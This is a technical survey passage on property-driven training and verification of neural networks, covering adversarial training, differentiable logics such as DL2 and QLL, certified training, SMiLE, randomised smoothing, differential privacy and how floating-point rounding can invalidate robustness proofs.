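Without a penalty, the difference is 10 points. It falls to 8 with λ = 1 and to 4 with λ = 3. From λ = 4 upwards it is 2, so the requirement holds. If the objective penalises the square of the excess instead, λ = 10 leaves a difference of about 2.2, and no finite λ brings it down to 2. Constrained training methods adjust λ automatically, raising it as long as the model breaks the requirement.

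In this example, we can calculate both the violation and the minimum of the objective, but training a neural network requires searching for them.

### Where the proof gets lost

Training usually checks for violations only near the training examples. Even if it removed every violation there, the network could still violate the property near a new input, as Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network often did.

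In *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) extend the search to any box of inputs, which could contain every possible reading of a set of sensors. But a box needs fixed limits for each input, and some rules do not have them. One of their rules applies when a gliding drone is far above its planned path, a condition that depends on the drone's height and horizontal position together. To fit the rule into a box, they took the horizontal position from a training example, so the search again depended on the training data.

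The search can also miss violations because it follows the gradient. Network B, from the earlier example, computes x except in a very narrow dip around 4.5. A violation of monotonicity at the training example x = 4 is a larger input with a smaller output, such as 4.5, where the output is 2.5 lower than at 4. But the slope of B is 1 everywhere outside the dip, so a search that starts at 4.2 and moves toward smaller outputs goes left until it is back at 4, and finds no violation.

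Finally, the penalty rarely reaches zero, and a small average can hide a large violation. An average penalty of 0.001 over 10,000 examples could come from a single example with a penalty of 10.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known method of this kind. The property is that every image within distance δ of a training image gets the right label. There is no separate penalty, because the method replaces the ordinary training loss with the worst loss nearby:

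average over the training examples of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ]

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network in a reasonable time, so each training step approximates it:

1. Start at the training image or at a random point near it.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved further than δ from its original value, put it back at the limit.
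4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 20 times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

Steps 1 to 4 are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The loss it finds can be lower than the true worst-case loss but never higher. Adversarial training therefore reduces only a lower bound, which doesn't limit how high the true worst-case loss can be. The weights also change after every search, so the last attack in training targeted slightly different weights from the final ones.

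Adversarial training makes networks much harder to attack in practice, but it does not make them easy to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers fail to prove the robustness of adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Some of these networks may well be robust around most images, but nobody can tell which ones are robust.

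### Turning a rule into a loss

Adversarial training covers only robustness. For other rules, developers can use a differentiable logic, which translates a logical statement into a number that gradient descent can lower. DL2, a widely used example from 2019, gives a true statement the value 0 and a false one a positive value. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists its main translations:

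| Statement | Loss |
|---|---|
| x ≤ y | max(x − y, 0) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

"If A then B" becomes "not A, or B", and DL2 handles "not" by reversing the comparison inside it.

Another rule for the drone requires the controller's output f to lie between 0.184 and 0.19 when the drone is close to its path and at a suitable angle. This is an "and" of two comparisons, so the loss is

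max(0.184 − f, 0) + max(f − 0.19, 0)

An output of 0.192 has a loss of 0.002, and any output within the limits has a loss of 0.

Multiplying the losses for the parts of an "or" gives zero when any part is true, as it should. But it can also give a clear violation a small loss. The ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score is an "or" of four comparisons, one with each of the other pieces of advice. If "clear of conflict" is worse than the others by 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is the product of these numbers, which is only 0.005.

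DL2 has a theorem that the loss is zero if and only if the network satisfies the rule. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object that this is of little use, because in practice the loss is never exactly zero. The theorem also doesn't explain why lowering the loss should make the rule hold more often. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) used a proof assistant to check properties of DL2 and several other logics, and corrected errors in earlier work. Such proofs make the translation of rules into losses more trustworthy, but they don't prove anything about a particular network.

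Training on these losses changes how networks behave. An ordinarily trained drone controller kept its output within the required range of 0.184 to 0.19 for only 23 per cent of random inputs in the region, and an attack found a violation near every test point. After training with DL2, the output stayed in that range for every random input, and the attack found no violation near 95 per cent of the test points. But the typical prediction error almost tripled, from 0.00036 to 0.00104. Flinkow and colleagues themselves write that loss-based methods give almost no guarantees.

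### What a verifier found after the attacks had failed

In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan found that a network can score perfectly against an attack even when a verifier can prove the property for only a few inputs. They trained small MNIST networks to satisfy a robustness rule that limits how much the output may change when each pixel changes by at most 0.4. They measured "constraint security", the share of test images for which a PGD attack finds no violation. They then ran a verifier on 500 randomly chosen test images at three perturbation sizes.

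| Training | Accuracy | Constraint security | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | Proved at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 79.7% | 3 of 444 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| DL2 | 93.1% | 100% | 384 of 413 | 183 of 331 | 73 of 356 |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.9% | 100% | 368 of 397 | 157 of 301 | 27 of 293 |

For the DL2 network, the attack found no violations, but the verifier proved the rule for 73 of 356 images at 0.4, or 20.5 per cent. The denominators are smaller than 500 probably because they leave out images that the verifier could not settle in time. If so, the true share for all 500 images is between 14.6 per cent, if all 144 missing images break the rule, and 43.4 per cent, if they all satisfy it, which is still less than half of the 100 per cent that the attack suggested.

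The results for the ordinary network show how misleading an attack can be. If the denominators are read the same way, the verifier found a violation for all 500 images at 0.4, while the attack found no violation for four fifths of the test images.

A second experiment used photographs of dice. The network had to recognise the three visible faces, and the rule was that it must never report two opposite faces, since nobody can see both at once. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan report in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* that the verifier proved the rule for 0 of 49 images after DL2 training and for 66 of 66 after training with their own smoother logic. Both networks recognised the faces with 91.3 per cent accuracy.

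This comparison is less clear than it looks. The DL2 result leaves out 20 of the 69 test images, and the other result leaves out 3. DL2 training had also failed by the ordinary standard, with a constraint security of only 37.7 per cent. The attack had already broken the rule on 43 images, and the verifier seems to have found violations on at least 6 more. The poster reports a single result for each logic and no variation between training runs. Even 66 proofs out of 66 are only statistical evidence about other photographs. By the same 3/n reasoning, the network could still break the rule near about 4 per cent of similar images.

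### A loss that does not go flat

One weakness of DL2 is that its loss stops changing once a rule holds. Suppose an output must not exceed 1 and is 0.9 at a training example. The DL2 loss is zero there and stays zero after a small step in any direction, so the attack has no slope to follow, even if a violation is close by.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic, QLL, without this cut-off. The statement x ≤ y becomes simply x − y, so in the example the loss is −0.1 and its slope still points towards larger outputs. If a and b are the losses of two statements, then

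A and B: (1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

A or B: −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

As p grows, these approach the larger and the smaller of the two losses. At any finite p, both statements influence the gradient, so training can improve both at once.

They trained each kind of network five times with different random seeds and gave the verifier 30 seconds for each check. The table shows the average share of checked test images for which the verifier found a proof, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points. The QLL networks used p = 5.

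| Rule | Largest pixel change | Ordinary | DL2 | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: the right class's score stays above a limit | 0.1 | 2.0% (1.9) | 24.2% (10.3) | 93.4% (9.4) |
| MNIST: the right class keeps the highest score | 0.2 | 0% (0) | 10.4% (21.6) | 46.0% (23.2) |
| Fashion MNIST: the right class outscores footwear for clothes, and clothes for footwear | 0.1 | 19.0% (0) | 31.0% (19.0) | 87.2% (12.3) |
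| Dice: never two opposite faces | 4/255 | 12.4% (12.1) | 13.5% (16.2) | 69.7% (17.4) |
| Dice: exactly one of each opposite pair | 4/255 | 6.2% (6.2) | 3.2% (3.0) | 14.7% (10.3) |

DL2 does badly because training with it flattens the loss that its own attack relies on, and the first rule shows this most clearly. An attack that followed DL2's own loss found no violations on the test images, but an attack on the same networks that followed a QLL loss found violations on 37.3 per cent of them. The verifier proved the rule for 24.2 per cent of the images, could not settle 29.2 per cent, and found violations for the rest, nearly half. STL, a third logic without a cut-off, got the same score as QLL on this rule, which supports this explanation.

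With QLL, the attack's results were closer to the verifier's. On the second rule, the attack found violations for 32 per cent of the test images, and the verifier for 24 per cent of the images it checked. Most of the remaining difference came from the 30 per cent that the verifier could not settle. Accuracy on this task fell from 97.6 to 96.1 per cent.

The results for the dice fell short of the earlier perfect score, even though the allowed change was only a quarter as large and the logic was a later one built on similar ideas. Over five runs, the average share with a proof was 70 per cent, and only 15 per cent for the stricter rule.

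Flinkow and colleagues do not prove a bound that connects a network's QLL loss to whether the network satisfies the rule. They set λ so that the rule's gradient was half as long as the task loss's gradient. This balances the two goals but does not force the violation to zero.

The smooth version of "or" can give a negative loss, which normally means that the rule holds, even when both statements are false. For example, if two statements each fail by 0.1 and p = 5, the combined loss is 0.1 − ln(2)/5, or about −0.04.

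Capucci and colleagues prove that every value of the loss, not only zero, has a logical meaning. The value measures how well a statement holds in a logic where proofs come in degrees. But the theorem covers only statements without "for all". Handling "for all" still requires a search for the worst input, and there is no proof that the search finds it.

### Why robust weights are harder to find than attacks

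A better training algorithm would not necessarily solve the problem, because its task is harder than the attacker's. Marro and Lombardi compare two questions about a ReLU classifier and an input x₀:

- Is there an input within distance ε of x₀ that gets a different class?
- Are there weights for which no input within distance ε of x₀ gets a different class?

They prove that the attacker's question is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues had shown for properties in general. The trainer's question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer could solve in NP time if it could also get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. Most experts believe that this class is strictly larger than NP. Checking proposed weights means proving that no attack exists, which can't be done by running the network on a few inputs.

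The proof builds a network that computes a yes/no formula, in which some of the variables are weights and the others are inputs. The network changes its answer exactly when the formula is true, so weights are robust if no input makes the formula true. For example, in the formula "(a or b) and not b", let a be a weight and b an input. If a is "yes", the input b = "no" makes the formula true, so the network changes its answer. If a is "no", neither value of b makes the formula true, so this weight is robust. With 100 variables of each kind, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings of the weights, and for each setting there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs that might make the formula true.

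This result concerns the hardest cases. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in the proof without considering how likely they are to arise from real data, and they leave open how hard typical cases are. The theorem does not show that robust weights are rare or that gradient descent cannot find them. It also depends on restricting the weights. If every weight could be zero, finding a robust network would be trivial, because an all-zero network gives every input the same class. Each problem in the theorem therefore specifies which weights are allowed. Developers face a similar restriction because they want the network to be accurate.

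Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. That is plausible, but they also mention simpler reasons. An attacker can concentrate on one input at a time, while a defender has to protect a large part of the input space without losing much accuracy.

Developers can train a network by any method that seems to work and then use a verifier to check whether it has the property. This is still hard in the worst case, but it only requires proving that one network has no counterexample, not searching all possible weights for such a network.

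### Certified training

Certified training replaces the gradient search with a calculation that cannot miss a violation. For each training example, it takes the whole box of allowed inputs and bounds the network's scores, usually with interval arithmetic. It then computes the loss for the worst scores within those bounds. The three losses are always in this order:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bounds

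Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, which may be less than the true worst-case loss. Certified training lowers a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it also limits the true worst-case loss. If the computed bounds show that the correct class scores highest for every allowed perturbation of an example, they prove that the network is robust around that example with its weights at that moment.

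The drawback is that the bounds can be much too wide. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x from 0 to 2, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. If the limit is 1.5, certified training penalises a violation of 0.5 that does not exist. It could remove the penalty by halving the network's output, which would make the predictions wrong. Or it could find the weights for

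1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which is the same function on this range. Here interval arithmetic gives exactly 0 to 1, so the proof costs no accuracy. How much accuracy certified training costs depends on whether such weights exist and whether training finds them.

Sometimes they do not exist. Suppose the points 2 and 6 are negative and the point 4 is positive, and each label must hold all the way to the midpoints, 3 and 5. The network

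1 − ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(4 − x)

does this perfectly. Between 3.1 and 4.9, its output is never below 0.1. But interval arithmetic assumes that both ReLUs can reach 0.9 at once, although one of them is always zero, and gives a lower bound of −0.8. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no ReLU network of any shape avoids this problem for three such points. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a limit even when there are gaps between the regions. If the label has to hold only within 0.5 of each point, nine points in a row with alternating labels are already too many.

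These theorems do not determine the loss of accuracy on real images. Image benchmarks usually test small changes to images that are far apart, so the regions around those images do not touch. Mirman and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that networks with more layers can approximate a wide range of functions in a form that interval arithmetic can analyse. The limits apply to interval arithmetic, and a complete verifier can still prove that the network for the three points is robust.

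### What the guarantee costs, and where it comes from

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that small changes to the image cannot alter the answer. In 2021, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.5 per cent, according to Mirman and colleagues. Ordinary networks classified more than 95 per cent of the images correctly.

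Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that networks from certified training still generally do far worse on unaltered data than ordinary ones. The size of the gap depends on each method's settings, which trade accuracy for proofs, and most earlier papers reported only one combination. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched the whole range of settings for the best combinations. For most methods they found settings that beat the published results on both accuracy and proven robustness, so poor tuning caused part of the reported loss in accuracy. But they also found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had claimed, especially for larger perturbations.

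De Palma found another way to reduce the accuracy lost in certified training. An adversarially trained network serves as the teacher for a second network, which goes through certified training while also learning to match the teacher's internal features. This significantly improved the trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness, and the second network could be proved robust on far more inputs than its teacher.

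The best current methods do not even train on a proven bound. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses the loss

α · (loss from the bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss found by an attack)

If α is below 1, this mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low. Another method, SABR, computes bounds only for a small box around the point an attack found and ignores the rest of the allowed region. Both methods give up the certificate during training because this produces more accurate networks, so a verifier must provide the proof afterwards.

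Verifying a network can take more computing time than training it. In the QLL experiments, training took about 3 days and 17 hours and verification about 8 days and 19 hours, even though the networks were deliberately small. If verification fails, the developers can retrain the network and run the verifier again, but repeating these steps is not guaranteed to produce a proof.

A verifier's proof is valid whatever the training objective was. The ACAS Xu networks were trained only to reproduce a table, yet they passed most of their checks. The first dice network trained with DL2 had the rule in its objective, but the verifier proved the rule for none of the test images.

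## Which methods do give a guarantee, and what does it rest on?

Developers who train a network first and verify it afterwards cannot know in advance whether they will get a proof. Other methods build the guarantee into the network's structure, secure it during training, or enforce it each time the network makes a prediction. Francobaldi lists 25 methods for making networks obey a property and rates 13 of them as giving a full guarantee. Most of the 13 handle only one kind of property, such as monotonicity. Two accept any rule about a single run of the network, but none accepts every rule that compares two runs.

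### Structures that cannot break the rule

A ReLU network is monotone for any nonnegative weights, so gradient descent restricted to such weights cannot produce a non-monotone network. But the restriction also rules out some monotone functions, because these networks can represent only functions whose slope never decreases. The monotone network for predicting wear, ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x − 1), is ruled out because its slope drops from 1 to ½.

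*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* describes a looser structure. It takes a network g whose slope always stays between −λ and λ, and adds a straight line:

f(x) = g(x) + λx

The slope of f then lies between 0 and 2λ, so f never decreases. With λ = 1, this form includes the wear network. The developers have to choose λ, and f cannot match the true function wherever that function's slope exceeds 2λ.

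Averaging can guarantee a symmetry, such as a classifier giving the same scores after an image is rotated by 90 degrees. The program runs the network on the image in all four orientations and averages the scores. Such a rotation only changes the order of the four runs, so the average stays the same for any network. The guarantee covers only quarter turns, and a rotation of ten degrees can still change the answer.

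The same method makes a hiring model individually fair. The model scores each CV twice, once with the sex recorded as male and once as female, and the two scores are averaged. If a CV gets 70 as male and 60 as female, its final score is 65 either way, which is also the best single score for those biased records. The proof requires no assumptions about the data or the training.

### Correcting the output

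A last layer can enforce a rule about a single output by moving any forbidden output to the nearest allowed one, a step called projection. Suppose the doses of two medicines must not add up to more than 10, and the earlier layers produce 7 and 5. The last layer then outputs 6 and 4, the nearest allowed pair.

Projection never makes a prediction worse if the correct answer obeys the rule and the allowed set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is because the projected output is then at least as close to every allowed point as the original output was. If the right doses are 6 and 3, the squared error falls from 5 to 1.

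This also explains why such a layer doesn't have to limit what a network can learn. If an ordinary network comes within 0.01 of a function that obeys the rule, the projected network does too. *HardNet* (2024) similarly proves that its networks, which satisfy their constraints by construction, can still approximate the functions that developers want.

Correcting the training labels is much less effective than correcting the outputs. Francobaldi tried both on synthetic tasks with random linear rules. One approach moved every training label that broke a rule to the nearest allowed value, then trained the network as usual. Even though all the training labels then obeyed the rules, the networks broke the hardest rules on almost 20 per cent of test inputs on average, and on more than half in the worst cases.

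Projection can be slow if the allowed set is complicated. In another of Francobaldi's experiments, a classifier assigned several labels to each input, and certain pairs of labels were forbidden. Finding the nearest allowed combination made predictions up to 8,192 times slower than an ordinary network's.

Projecting one output at a time cannot enforce a rule that compares two runs, because neither output is wrong on its own. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) solves this for individual fairness by majority vote. For each applicant, the method runs the network on every combination of the protected features, such as two sexes and five races, and leaves the rest of the application unchanged. If the network accepts seven of these ten versions, the method accepts all ten. All ten get the same answer, so there is no counterexample. Ties count as acceptance, so if sex is the only protected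 feature and has two values, the method accepts every applicant whose two versions get different answers from the network.

The vote works because each applicant belongs to exactly one group. Robustness does not divide inputs into separate groups, because an image can be close to a second one, and the second close to a third, without the first being close to the third. Requiring every pair of close images to get the same answer would therefore give all images the same answer, as in the ten-step walk from a 3 to an 8.

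### SMiLE puts a box around the last hidden layer

Francobaldi's own method, SMiLE, makes a proof possible without analysing most of the network. It divides the network into a backbone and a head. The backbone is every layer except the final one, and turns the input into a list of numbers z. The head is the final layer, which computes weighted sums of those numbers and adds constants.

Two small extra networks take the same input and predict a lower and an upper limit for each number in z. These limits form a box. If the backbone produces a number outside its limits, the network clips it to the nearest limit before passing it to the head, so the head receives only values inside the box, whatever the backbone computes. If the head satisfies the rule for every point in every box, the whole network satisfies it.

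Suppose z is a single number, the box runs from 0 to 3, the head computes 2z + 1, and the output must not exceed 6. The output at z = 3 is 7, so z = 3 is a counterexample. The smallest repair to the two weights, measured by the sum of the squared changes, gives 1.7z + 0.9. This is exactly 6 at z = 3 and lower everywhere else in the box, so the limit now holds however many weights the backbone has.

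For rules about a single run, the training has three phases:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training, but after every gradient step, search all the boxes for the counterexample that would take the largest shift of the output to repair. Then change the head's weights as little as possible to repair it, along with other recent counterexamples.
3. Stop training for accuracy, and repeat the search and repair until no counterexample is left.

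The proof is the final search, which covers every input that meets the rule's condition and every point in the corresponding box. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) point out in *SMLE*, an earlier version of the method, that this search takes only polynomial time if the limits and the rule are linear. If the program stops before it has removed every counterexample, it can still report an upper bound on the largest violation. No theorem guarantees that the third phase will succeed, although it did for every SMiLE network in Francobaldi's main experiments.

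Rules that compare two runs are harder to enforce. The search can choose a point from each of two boxes, and it picks opposite corners to make the outputs differ as much as possible. Repairing only the head would make its output almost constant. For these rules, SMiLE therefore also adjusts the networks that predict the limits and adds the violation to the training loss as a penalty.

Even then, the search can pick two different points from a single input's box, so it cannot prove exact monotonicity unless the head is constant across each box. Francobaldi's monotonicity rule therefore lets the output fall by up to a small tolerance.

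### How well SMiLE performs

On the synthetic safety tasks, Francobaldi found that SMiLE was about as accurate as projecting the outputs of an ordinary network. Its average R² was 0.82, where 1 means perfect predictions. Many of the rules conflicted with the data, so no network that obeyed them could have scored 1. The 2024 version of SMiLE was slightly less accurate than its baselines.

The robustness task was to decide whether an MNIST digit is a zero. The table shows the results on 1,000 test images when each pixel may change by up to 0.1. CROWN-IBP is a form of certified training. The SMiLE network comes with a proof that pixel changes within this limit move its score by at most 1.25.

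| Training | Correct | Correct under attack | Correct and proved robust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 66.8% | none attempted | 136 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 14,138 s |
| SMiLE | 97.2% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 7,717 s |

The 90.6 per cent is only slightly better than the result of a network that always answers "not a zero". Because only about a tenth of MNIST digits are zeros, that network would be right, and provably robust, on about 90 per cent of images. CROWN-IBP did much better because it only has to make the network robust in regions around actual images, while SMiLE limits how much the score can change across the whole input space, including meaningless static.

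SMiLE's advantage is speed at the time of use. It took 0.03 seconds to predict and certify, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP and 0.02 seconds for an ordinary prediction without a certificate. But its training took 57 times as long as ordinary training.

One fairness task was to predict from the COMPAS records whether a defendant would reoffend. Francobaldi limited how far the score could change if only the defendant's race changed. SMiLE was about as accurate as ordinary training and more accurate than *CertiFair*, which adds an upper bound on unfairness to the training loss. CertiFair's training proves fairness only if that bound reaches exactly zero. Otherwise, a verifier has to check the network afterwards.

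However, the comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, a network that does not receive the defendant's race. Such a network satisfies this rule perfectly with no special training. In addition, SMiLE's guarantee covers only the score, not the decision. Even the strictest limit, 0.2, allows a change of race to move the predicted probability of reoffending from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent, which would reverse the decision. The loosest limit, 1.0, allows a move from 38 to 62 per cent.

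### False counterexamples

Ignoring the backbone produces some false counterexamples. In the example with the limit of 6, the backbone might never produce a z above 2. The original output would then never have exceeded 5, and the repair would have restricted the head unnecessarily.

Francobaldi tested ten different rules on one of the synthetic tasks and found that about 15 per cent of the counterexamples were false. Ordinary training tends to widen the boxes, because a wide box lets the backbone work without clipping. When Francobaldi added a penalty for wide boxes, the share of false counterexamples fell below 2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

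The search took about the same time for every backbone size, while exact checks of the larger networks often failed to finish within 300 seconds. But the largest backbone had only 72 ReLUs, and the exact checks used a general-purpose optimiser. Specialised verifiers can prove or disprove some properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs, in seconds. SMiLE's advantage over a specialised verifier might therefore be smaller.

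### Can training preserve fairness at every step?

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start from a network that is provably fair and try to keep it fair throughout training. A nearly untrained network is easy to verify. The verifier Fairify proved their six starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes each. But when Fairify's developers ran it on 25 ordinarily trained classifiers, it found violations in 19 and could not determine whether the other six were fair.

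During training, the method sometimes replaces an applicant's protected feature with a random value. It sets the probability of replacement so that, on average, the gradients do not push the network towards treating groups differently. In tests on six datasets, changing the protected feature did not change the decision for any test applicant. Average accuracy was 80.2 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent for ordinary training, and training on census data took 2 per cent longer.

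Zhang and Sun's theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that nobody needs to verify the finished network. They prove only that the network is *expected* to remain fair after a training step, and their proof treats each step as so small that the network changes linearly. For example, if the weight on a protected feature starts at zero and moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, its expected value stays at zero, but its actual value after one step is certain not to be zero. The decisions may still be fair, since a small change in the score often leaves the decision the same, but proving this would require a verifier.

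### Certificates for single inputs

SMiLE's robustness guarantee makes it possible to certify single predictions or warn users about them, which is the approach Francobaldi favours for classifiers. If no allowed change can move the score by more than 1.25, a score of 2 cannot fall below zero, so the answer is certified. A score of 1 could fall below zero, so the user gets a warning.

Other certificates use a Lipschitz constant L, here the steepest slope of the gap between two class scores. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes the check:

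gap between the scores > L · r

Here r is the distance to be certified. If the gap is 0.6 and L is 1.5, the answer cannot change within a distance of 0.4. Calculating an upper bound for L requires only the weights, and checking an input then takes milliseconds. The bound is often too high because it covers all inputs at once, so some robust inputs do not get a certificate.

Randomised smoothing works for any network, even one whose weights are secret. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The program adds random noise to each pixel many times, runs the network on all the noisy copies and gives the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, with p above one half, no change smaller than

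r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard bell curve stays below with probability p. The formula holds because moving the image only moves the cloud of noisy copies. A short move leaves most of the cloud where it was, so it cannot change the answers for too many copies.

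Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so we have to estimate p. If 10,000 random copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a distance of 1.6. Ten times as many copies would extend it only to about 1.9.

Francobaldi seems too harsh in putting randomised smoothing in the weakest class, with methods that only satisfy a property on some share of test examples. Each certificate covers every change within its radius, including the worst one an attacker could choose. The only element of chance is the program's own noise, which may produce an unrepresentative sample. At 99.9 per cent confidence, that leads to a wrong certificate at most once in a thousand attempts on average.

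### Privacy comes from the algorithm

Differential privacy is a hard case for Francobaldi's argument, because it gives a guarantee despite noisy data and a heuristic training algorithm. It limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the trained network. Take any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible trained networks. Training is differentially private if

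P(result in S, from the first dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S, from the second) + δ

In this formula, ε and δ measure privacy loss, not distances between inputs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, someone who is 50 per cent sure that Alice's record was in the data cannot become more than 73 per cent sure by studying the network.

Abadi and colleagues adapted gradient descent to meet this definition in 2016. Each step works as follows:

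1. Compute the gradient for each training example separately.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C.
3. Add the gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

One person's record can change the sum by at most C, however unusual the record is, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each step still reveals a little, but there are rules for adding up these privacy losses, so the developers can calculate the total from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of examples in each batch. The result holds for any dataset, even a tiny one full of errors, and for any loss function, whether or not training converges.

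A guarantee requires a change made specifically to secure the property, but not good data, an optimal solution or a special training objective. For privacy, that change is clipping the gradients and adding noise. Ordinary gradient descent comes with no such guarantee. The noise usually reduces accuracy, and private training does not make a network robust or fair.

Differential privacy is not strictly a counterexample to Francobaldi's claim, because the thesis excludes privacy from the properties it considers. A rule of the form "Q implies R" refers only to the finished function. Two developers could end up with the same weights, one through private training and one without, so no verifier could tell from the network whether the training was private.

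### An algorithm that can refuse to answer

Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2019, use data to guarantee properties such as group fairness. The user states a limit on some undesirable behaviour and the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data, then tests it on the rest. If the test cannot show with enough confidence that the model stays within the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

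Suppose the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the user wants 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives the margin of error for the test. With 10,000 people from each group, the true gap is at most 3 points larger than the measured one, so a model with a measured gap of 1 point passes. With 1,000 people from each group, the margin is 9.4 points, so even a model with a measured gap of zero would fail, and the user would get no model.

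When data are scarce, the algorithm therefore returns no model rather than an unfair one. Noisy data are a bigger problem, because the test relies on the records being accurate. If the rule concerns qualified applicants but the records wrongly list some of them as unqualified, the algorithm may approve an unfair model.

The guarantee is statistical, with up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in this example, and it rests on the same assumptions as the 3/n rule. But it covers acceptance rates, which no "for all inputs" rule can express, and it holds however badly the candidate was trained.

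### Networks and rules that the methods do not cover

Many of these methods work only for certain networks. Francobaldi notes that SMiLE requires inputs of a fixed size, so it cannot yet handle text of varying length. It also does not support reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, or rules written as differential equations, which are common in physics. Mohammadi and colleagues assume a ReLU network that makes a yes/no decision.

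All the methods need someone to write the rule, and any mistake in the rule becomes part of the guarantee. If a doctor enters a maximum dose that is too low, the projection layer will enforce it, and some patients will get too little medicine. A fairness rule has to list the protected features, and listing race does not stop the network from using a postcode as a substitute for it.

### How rounding can break a proof

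Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The usual 32-bit format keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot store odd numbers above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

A computer working from left to right in this format gets 0, because the 1 disappears in the first addition. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Hardware that runs many additions in parallel may vary their order, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

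Even a simple monotone function can stop being monotone when computed in floating-point arithmetic. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always increases in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

Murray tested whether rounding can also produce false robustness certificates. The certificates came from a program that calculates with exact fractions and has its own proof of correctness. For three image classifiers, Murray found certified inputs where a tiny perturbation still changed the classifier's answer, because the classifiers themselves ran in 32-bit arithmetic. These perturbations measured between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory, they were several thousand times larger. At the distances people normally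 certify, an attack found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

Rounding becomes a serious problem if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier, then cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, cancelling such large numbers leaves large rounding errors. The classifier was still 98.3 per cent accurate, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier made at least 370 of its certificates (7.9 per cent) false.

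Szász and colleagues built networks that detect which machine they are running on. A sum that comes to 1 on one machine and 0 on another can act as a hidden switch, so a network can behave well in exact arithmetic and badly on a particular machine. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still be about the network in exact arithmetic, not the network as the machine computes it.

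Murray's solution is to require a larger gap between the scores:

gap > L · r + largest possible effect of rounding

The last term has to cover every input within the distance r, not just the one being certified. The method rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. It rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recovered most of those rejected. The theory has a computer-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not. The method also covers only certain activation functions, including ReLU, and assumes that the hardware follows the standard rules for rounding.

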